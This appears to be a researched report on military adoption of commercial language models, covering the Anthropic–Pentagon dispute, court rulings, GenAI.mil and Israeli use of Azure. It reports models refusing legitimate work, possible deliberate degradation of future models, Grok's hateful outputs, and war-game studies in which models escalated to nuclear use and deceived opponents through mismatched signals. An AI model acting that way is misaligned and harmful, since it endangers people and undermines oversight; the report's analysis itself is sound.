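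Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to announce the government-wide ban, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain designation in a post. He also forbade every company that does business with the US military from doing any business with Anthropic.

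The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth made his determination under two laws on 3 March. Negotiations had not quite ended when Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Judge Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, following the appeals court, gives 6 March.

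### Unreliable models or an unreliable supplier

In making Anthropic's case on weapons, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Language models can produce answers their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. An officer can discard a model's bad recommendation, but there may be nobody to stop an autonomous weapon from acting on one. Anthropic also has good reason to know how its models fail, and people would ordinarily expect a manufacturer to object to a use it considers unsafe.

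On surveillance, by contrast, Anthropic feared that Claude would be too capable for the existing law. US agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and until recently they lacked the staff to combine such records for millions of people. A language model could do this without a large staff. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appears to. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked the appeals court to hear the two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic.

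The Pentagon's best argument starts from the principle that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. A company may decline the work, but if it accepts and keeps control over some lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure what they have bought. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) called this "operational uncertainty" and said that Judge Lin's August 2026 judgment against the Pentagon gave it too little weight. Calling a supplier for permission would be unworkable in combat. Michael wrote that Anthropic's questions about the operation abroad had "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". The fear was that soldiers might die because a model refused a request during a mission.

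One worry is that Anthropic might interfere, but it cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government eventually dropped its claim that it could. The other is that the model might refuse a request because of its training, even if no one at Anthropic does anything. This danger is real, but an "any lawful use" clause would not remove it. Anthropic's rivals also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Testing a model on the actual work and keeping a second one available would protect soldiers better than changing the contract.

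The Pentagon has a stronger case about future versions. It will want newer models, each shaped by the developer's training choices. A developer that disapproved of a mission could train the next model in a way that made it handle the mission badly, whether deliberately or as a side effect of other changes. The department's evaluations would catch some of these problems but probably not all.

### Language models in war games

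*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models make military decisions by having them run eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario and in scenarios that opened with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, often through arms races and in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training produced the worst results.

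That design had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by asking 214 national security experts to play in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then having language models simulate the same teams. People and models broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior changed strongly with the scenario.

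The models in both studies are now several generations old. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven somewhat later models on 400 expert-written scenarios, using set questions rather than a game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended less escalation than Gemini 1.5 Pro and some open-weight models. The models also often recommended milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. An officer who asked one question at a time would be unlikely to notice such a bias.

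Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, and the models sometimes used a mismatch to deceive. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

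These findings support Anthropic's claim that current models should not make lethal decisions alone. The effect of the deadline is particularly relevant to targeting, because staff work under time pressure and testers might not think to vary it. But 21 games are a small sample, the study had no human comparison group, and a model may treat an obvious game as fiction. Developers have also released stronger models since the study. None of the four studies tested Claude Gov or Claude's reported work in Maven, where officers used it to query and summarise intelligence. A model might summarise reports well even if it makes bad decisions as a fictional president, but summarising well would not show that it could command safely.

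### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress allows challenges under one of them only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Differences between the laws' definitions explain much of why the courts reached different results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
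|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

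Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the bans in March. In her final judgment, she found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition and called the government's record "slim". The government's rationale consisted of Michael's memorandum, which gave no technical explanation of how Anthropic could disable a deployed model or why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden faults. The record also did not show which less drastic measures officials had considered, although the law allows a designation only if no such measure is reasonably available.

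Judge Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. To win on this point, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while clearing the company for secret work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth had also attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his own post. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting.

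The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Lin objected to the wider penalties, particularly the order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

The appeals judges had shown their views before they ruled. In April they declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

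Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote in the majority opinion in case No. 26-1049 that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority considered such manipulation a certainty because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

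The court had to decide only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not whether Claude was in fact dangerous. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that an operation would breach its terms. Both pieces of evidence look weaker given the California record, in which the refusals came from the commercial model the CDC used, and nothing showed whether the executive who asked about the operation was worried about its legality, Claude's ability or something else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also criticises the court for relying on refusals that Anthropic later resolved. A civilian agency's trouble with a different version shows that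 Claude can refuse legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse a soldier.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon's urgent need justified giving Anthropic a chance to respond only after the exclusion. On free speech, it concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract clause, not because of its views on AI safety. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from the same events. The timing does not show which reading is right, because Amodei's refusal on 26 February was both a contractual decision and a public criticism of the government. Hegseth's language supports Lin's reading, while the deadline he had tied to the clause supports the majority's.

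Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the law, it should also mean something subversive or deceptive. In her view, Congress had not been thinking of "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product. She warned that under the majority's interpretation, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be designated a threat. This is a serious problem because every commercial model with trained refusals seems to fit the majority's definition, so the secretary's judgement would largely determine which suppliers were excluded.

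The majority ended by naming the two dangers: "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and "unconstrained AI models hallucinating inappropriate targets". The ruling leaves the president and the secretary to balance them, at least for now, but the majority made no finding on which danger is greater.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former senior national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk, they complained that Hegseth had announced the designation first and supplied the reasons afterwards, and warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards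 that the Pentagon might dislike.

On 10 November, a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). The administration filed its opposition to full-court review on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to a later article by Foretek (2026). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, there was no reported decision on the request.

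The designation remains in force, but its reach is uncertain. Steptoe considers a formal exclusion order necessary to apply the ban broadly, and by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted one on the government's contracting website. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications". But RedState lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had permitted. Michael may have been referring to the company's general terms or to restrictions it had offered to drop.

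### Replacing Claude

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others and expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". The removal order's 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, so the department missed its own deadline by at least a few weeks. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often.

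The replacements include OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no figures, and he was defending a decision he had helped make. Users' preferences matter in software that people rely on all day, but speed and popularity do not show whether a model invents details in an intelligence summary or refuses an urgent request.

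The Pentagon has published no test results for either model on Maven. It has not said whether it evaluated them as it did each new version of Claude, or whether they refuse fewer military requests, although the danger of refusals in combat was part of its case against Claude. Replacing the model can also change how the systems built around it behave, since a prompt that worked well with Claude may produce a different answer from ChatGPT. During the phase-out, staff could have run Claude and its successors on the same intelligence questions and counted each model's errors and refusals, but no results from such a comparison are public.

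## GenAI.mil and commercial chatbots across the US military

The Pentagon also uses commercial language models for ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, a website it opened in December 2025, offers versions of the consumer chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. These versions run in a separate environment built for government data.

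All three suppliers and Anthropic had signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025. The CDAO (2025) announced the deals under a "commercial-first" policy and expected the companies to develop agents for many kinds of military work. It did not explain in the announcement how it had vetted the models. When a reporter asked, a defence official replied that the department would assess risks during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to say more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

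### From 80,000 users to 1.7 million

When the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly through tools that military laboratories had built. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, gave that figure at a conference in September 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that by then 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day.

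GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini alone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to immediately start using it in their daily work, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. The platform passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had reached 1.7 million by the beginning of July, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

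These totals include anyone who logged in once, perhaps only because the secretary had told them to. The half million regular users, about a sixth of the workforce, are a better measure of how much people rely on the service. The day after Mazol spoke, CDAO head Cameron Stanley claimed that up to two million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The number of weekly users can't exceed the number of people who have ever used a service, so Stanley may have been counting something else, such as visits.

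### What people do with it

OpenAI expected military staff to use ChatGPT to summarise policy documents, draft contract papers and write reports and checklists, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. The Pentagon suggests Grok for market research and supply chains. Hale (2026) writes in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have also used the platform for reports to Congress. Users can build their own agents for repetitive jobs and had made more than 100,000 by the summer.

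Some of these agents appear to save a lot of time. An Army captain who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force said one cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The task force builds on several platforms, so GenAI.mil may not account for all of the savings. Neither figure shows whether the output was as accurate as before.

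Some early users praised the platform for its help with memos, slides and award recommendations, while others saw an office tool with little military use or worried about invented facts, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Gemini checks its answers against stored Google search results to reduce such errors, but a few service members objected to this too because web pages can be wrong.

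The Pentagon has approved all three chatbots for Impact Level 5, its highest security level for unclassified data, which covers sensitive information such as personnel or maintenance records. Users may not enter classified material, but a model may produce something more sensitive than its sources. Garrett Lee, an executive at the software company Broadcom, gave the hypothetical example of a model combining maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment information. Each set is properly protected, but together they could show which units will be unfit to fight in the next 60 days.

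Officials' preference, more than any technical barrier, keeps the platform's models out of combat. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the models for it, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The unclassified network also keeps out most operational planning. But Mazol said the department would extend commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programmes. An approval process designed for travel forms would then not be a good precedent for work there.

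### How ChatGPT reached the platform

OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (9 February 2026) that ChatGPT would join the platform. An OpenAI official later expected it to be ready in early July, but it went live on 31 August, the same day as Grok.

A former defence official who had worked on such tests told Nextgov that the preparation was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. Engineers have to find enough computing power, record what each user may see and anticipate the requests people will make. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency carries out a form of red-teaming, in which testers act as an adversary and look for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

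These security checks are serious, but they do not measure how often ChatGPT misstates a regulation. The Department of War listed the product's functions and security accreditation in its announcement but gave no accuracy figures. Someone in the department may have measured accuracy, but users have no published error rate to help them decide how closely to check an answer.

### The January 2026 strategy

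Before work on ChatGPT began, Hegseth had demanded much faster delivery. In a six-page strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race and named seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil. Another project, Agent Network, covers agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The "any lawful use" clause that led to the break with Anthropic also comes from this memorandum.

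Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the CDAO to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The rule requires suppliers and the department to be able to deploy a model within 30 days, but does not require commanders to use every new model. It also does not list the tests a model must pass or remove any existing ones.

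Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, alongside security authorisations, contracting rules and hiring. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore waive rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself, but not acts of Congress. Those rules seem to include much of the detailed guidance on how to test AI. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers or to consult the testers before granting them.

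Hegseth justified all this on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though the memorandum gives no estimate of either. Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

The argument has some merit for office work. Newer models often make fewer mistakes, so a year of testing may leave staff with a worse tool in the meantime. Staff are also more tempted to use unapproved chatbots while they wait. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that people in the Pentagon were certainly doing so already. Giving staff an approved tool that is sometimes wrong may well be safer than having them put the same documents into private accounts.

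It is much weaker for targeting, because a commander cannot undo a strike the way a clerk can correct a memo. Hegseth wanted to learn from "continuous field experimentation", with feedback within days. That works when users can see the mistake, but someone who reads a fluent summary of 50 documents may never learn that the model left one out.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reject the idea that the military must choose between speed and testing. Kane advised Congress and two government departments, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They think much of the barrier removal is long overdue, but expect soldiers to bypass systems they have learned not to trust. They also cite the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Patriot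 did a single job and had been tested for decades, but the batteries ran largely automatically and their operators had become used to trusting them.

### How much testing fits into 30 days

Several comparable procedures have taken much longer than a month.

| Procedure | Documented duration |
|---|---|
| Security authorisation of a Pentagon system | Up to 12 to 18 months; nobody in a mid-2026 survey reported less than six (Kane and Chaudhry) |
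| Security clearance for a new engineer | Most of a year (Kane and Chaudhry) |
| Preparing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | Almost seven months (Nextgov) |
| One development and exercise cycle for Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps | 90 days (Probasco) |

A supplier new to the Pentagon therefore has almost no chance of meeting the 30-day target if it starts on release day. The target is more realistic for a new version of Gemini, because the environment, users and cleared staff are already in place and security officials would have to review only what had changed. The CDAO could also ask suppliers for access before public release, which would allow more time for testing without breaking the rule.

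Testing the answers is harder to compress. Thirty days contain about 21 working days. Suppose that six of them go on installing the model, preparing questions and reaching a decision. If ten experts then each check 40 answers a day for 15 days, they check 6,000 answers. Even if they find no serious error, the true error rate need not be zero. The highest rate p that is still compatible with n flawless answers, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from:

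(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For 6,000 answers, p is about 0.0005, or one serious error in 2,000. At that rate, half a million regular users asking one question a day would get 250 serious errors daily. The result is also an average over everything the experts asked. If they divided the 6,000 answers evenly among 100 kinds of task, each would get 60, and the model could still be wrong up to 5% of the time on any one of them. The same ten people would need about three years to bring the overall limit down to one in 100,000.

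Automated tests can cover far more questions than human testers can, but a person or a second model has to grade the answers, and a second model makes its own mistakes. A month is long enough to find frequent failures and to compare a new model with its predecessor on the same questions. It would also leave time for a short trial in which some volunteers see both models' answers. But a month is too short to rule out rare failures, or to learn how people behave once they have used a system long enough to stop checking its answers.

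The department also lacks testers. Kane and Chaudhry write that it relies on benchmarks from vendors, and its independent test office had lost about half its staff. Congressional auditors reported in October that the CDAO's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

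President Trump repeated the one-month target in a national security memorandum on 5 June. The memorandum made assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to this work. They propose provisional security approvals, which officials would review continuously, and a separate, mandatory performance test. This seems a better way to save time than shortening every test equally, because most of the documented delay is in security approval, though the performance test would still need staff.

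### What the contracts contain

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the four companies' contracts through its lawsuit, though many of the pages are heavily blacked out. The companies agreed to brief officials on how their models perform, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

All four also promised "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their next models might bring. There is good reason to ask developers, who see a model months before anyone else does, but they also want to sell it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and said that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence. Such forecasts could still be useful if someone independent checked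 them, but the released pages do not show who would.

OpenAI's contract of 27 February 2026 for classified networks provides for company engineers to work inside military commands and help staff use the system. It also has a blacked-out section on system oversight. The documents from Google and xAI have no similar section, but this difference may mean little because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

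### The "minimal refusal rates" document

An earlier version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, also caused a dispute. It required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the department proposed this wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

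The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. On 6 February both sides signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the signed contract, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard that. Days later the lawyer said that the text was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.

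There is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the words. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted them. The two versions of P00003 may have the same number, which would explain both the signature and the denials, but only the promised document can settle the question.

What the two sides would count as a refusal matters more than the wording. The public version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, so an officer with a lawful reason to ask could not use it for that task. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards, but it could also mean a model that refuses only unlawful requests. To tell which, testers would need to measure both how often the model refuses legitimate military requests and how often it complies with prohibited ones. The disputed clause mentions only refusals, so a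 model that obeyed every order would fully meet it. The heading about testing mission models reappears in the contract of 27 February, but officials blacked out the text beneath it.

### OpenAI's safeguards on classified networks

OpenAI published its own account a day after signing, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It claimed to protect its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions better than earlier agreements had. Anthropic had relied mainly on its usage policy. OpenAI added technical controls:

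- The models run only in the cloud and never on a weapon or other device in the field.
- OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that check how people use the model for forbidden purposes.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work.

The classifiers are probably the most important of these. Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. The public doesn't know what its staff can see on a secret network or whether they may block a request.

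OpenAI argues, less convincingly, that a model that stays in the cloud cannot control a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon needs a model on board. That is true of a drone without a data link. But a connected weapon could in principle receive a target from a model in a data centre, so the limit also depends on the classifiers and the contract.

The contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit might weaken if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published extract gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the phrase about human control has no date, and the full text is secret.

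OpenAI obtained firmer wording on surveillance after criticism. An amendment announced on 2 March rules out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which had been one of Anthropic's main worries. The Pentagon also confirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service.

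OpenAI can update its classifiers during a mission, which could change what soldiers receive. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI after finding the prospect of such control alarming in Anthropic's case, even though Anthropic could not make such changes once Claude was deployed. The arrangement may be sensible, since somebody has to repair faulty safeguards, but it makes the department more dependent on its supplier. The Pentagon has reduced that dependence by authorising more AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks. It had authorised eight by May, up from one, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

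### Heidy Khlaaf's case against commercial models

Khlaaf's objection is about the standard such models should have to meet. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants first establish how much risk is acceptable, then look for evidence that the design stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. The Pentagon's standard for its own equipment, MIL-STD-882, also sets thresholds for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have skipped the step of establishing an acceptable level of risk. No legislature or regulator has set a threshold for foundation models, so the companies choose which risks to measure and how much risk is tolerable.

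They also argue that AI systems should meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical machines, because AI fails in ways that are hard to predict and unlike human mistakes. They reject the common defence that a model only has to do better than an average person.

In 2025 Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the four companies' models would probably fall short of those thresholds. She based this on published evaluations, not on tests of military versions. She said commercial models pose a greater security threat than models built for military use, because anyone can plant misleading pages in the web data that developers train them on. A model trained further on military data may also reveal some of that data in its answers. She saw risks in office work too, because small errors in routine documents can accumulate until they affect an intelligence assessment or a decision.

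OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer DefenseScoop's questions. Anthropic pointed to its "rigorous safety testing", a certificate for its management of AI, and public rankings in which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding invented facts. The rankings show that Claude compared well with its rivals, but even the top-ranked model can fall short of a fixed safety threshold. The CDAO's promise to assess risks during prototyping is a better answer in principle, because a threshold makes sense only for a particular use.

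Shanahan took a position between the two. He was happy for staff to experiment, but wanted the government to see the companies' test results and run its own tests before anyone relied on a model in operations. He also wanted the department to have the model weights, which would let it examine a model much more closely. Anthropic said it does not share its weights.

Khlaaf's case is strongest for targeting and anything else connected to a weapon. A threshold designed to prevent deaths has little bearing on a slide presentation, where it seems fair to compare the model with the person who would otherwise write it. But even in office work, an average error rate doesn't show how many people receive the same wrong answer. Half a million clerks make different mistakes, which colleagues often notice, but if they all use the same three models, they may all receive the same wrong answer, and their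 colleagues may check it with the same model.

### Grok's record

Grok had the most public failures of the three when the Pentagon adopted it. Shortly before the July 2025 contracts, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Khlaaf traced this to a change xAI had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's question. When Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the chatbot was in another scandal because it had generated sexual images of real people without their consent, and the images had spread on X.

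Both episodes are evidence about xAI's controls, though neither shows that Grok is bad at analysing a supply chain, and the military version runs separately from the one on X. The first also exposes a weakness in any test before release, because a developer can later alter a model's behaviour with a few lines of text, without changing the model itself. If a deployer had tested Grok a week earlier, the results would have been valid at the time but would not have covered the altered behaviour.

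As a possible safeguard, Hegseth's memorandum bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "objectivity". A model that its maker has nudged towards a political view should fail such a benchmark, provided that testers repeat the test after every change to the model. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, the Pentagon described Grok's reasoning modes and security level when it launched the military version. Outsiders, however, have no access to an objectivity score for it.

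On 20 October 2026 the department issued contract templates for enforcing the administration's rules on truthful and neutral models. Under the White House guidance behind the templates, a vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose the system prompts and filters it adds, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains. It is less clear whether a developer must report each change to its own system prompt, the kind of change that caused Grok's failure in 2025.

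## Military use outside the developer's view in Israel and China

The Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic over what their models could be used for, but other militaries have obtained commercial models without such talks. Israel's military bought access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft through its Azure cloud service. Chinese military researchers built on Meta's open-weight model Llama. OpenAI and Meta had usage policies that limited harmful or military uses, but neither had a contract with the military involved.

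### Microsoft and OpenAI services in the Gaza war

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The war that followed strained the Israeli military's servers, so it relied more on outside suppliers. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported from internal company data that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models rose to nearly 200 times its pre-attack level by March 2024. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024.

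The 200-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting level, and it doesn't separate intelligence work from office work. The contract is a better guide to the size of the relationship. According to the full Associated Press report, it was worth $133 million over three years from 2021, which made Israel Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The military had at least 635 subscriptions, some named after the units that used them, including "8200" for Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and is roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency.

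The company data did not show which OpenAI models the military used. According to a +972 Magazine article reposted by Transcend, Microsoft gave the military extensive access to GPT-4. OpenAI told the reporters it had no partnership with Israel's military. That may well be true, since the military bought the models from Microsoft, but it also means OpenAI's contract was with Microsoft and not with the military.

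An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military uses Azure to transcribe, translate and search the phone calls, texts and audio messages it collects. He could search for people giving each other directions, for example, then compare the result with targeting systems the military developed itself to find a location. Those systems include Lavender, which scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, and Gospel, which suggests targets for strikes. The commercial services were therefore used earlier in the process, and a mistake in a transcript could affect a later decision without anyone tracing it to the transcript.

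### Errors in translation and data

One officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The error could have put people discussing payments on target lists. The person checking the translation missed it at first, but the officer happened to be there and noticed it.

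He also found that the only incriminating evidence against several people in their profiles was a spreadsheet called "finals", an exam list naming at least 1,000 students.

Neither case shows that a Microsoft or OpenAI product failed. The officer did not name the translation software, and the spreadsheet case involved a mistake in the data. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech-recognition model, can produce text that nobody said, but it is unclear whether the military used Whisper. The account depends on a few people, most of them anonymous, and includes no error rate.

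The translation case is stronger evidence about human review. The military requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated call used to identify a target, and in this case the review nearly failed. Review can also catch errors only in the calls that someone checks. Unit 8200 reportedly aimed to store a million calls an hour. If the average call lasted three minutes, an hour's worth would take 50,000 hours to listen to. Software therefore has to choose which calls a person sees, and a call that would have cleared someone may never reach a reviewer.

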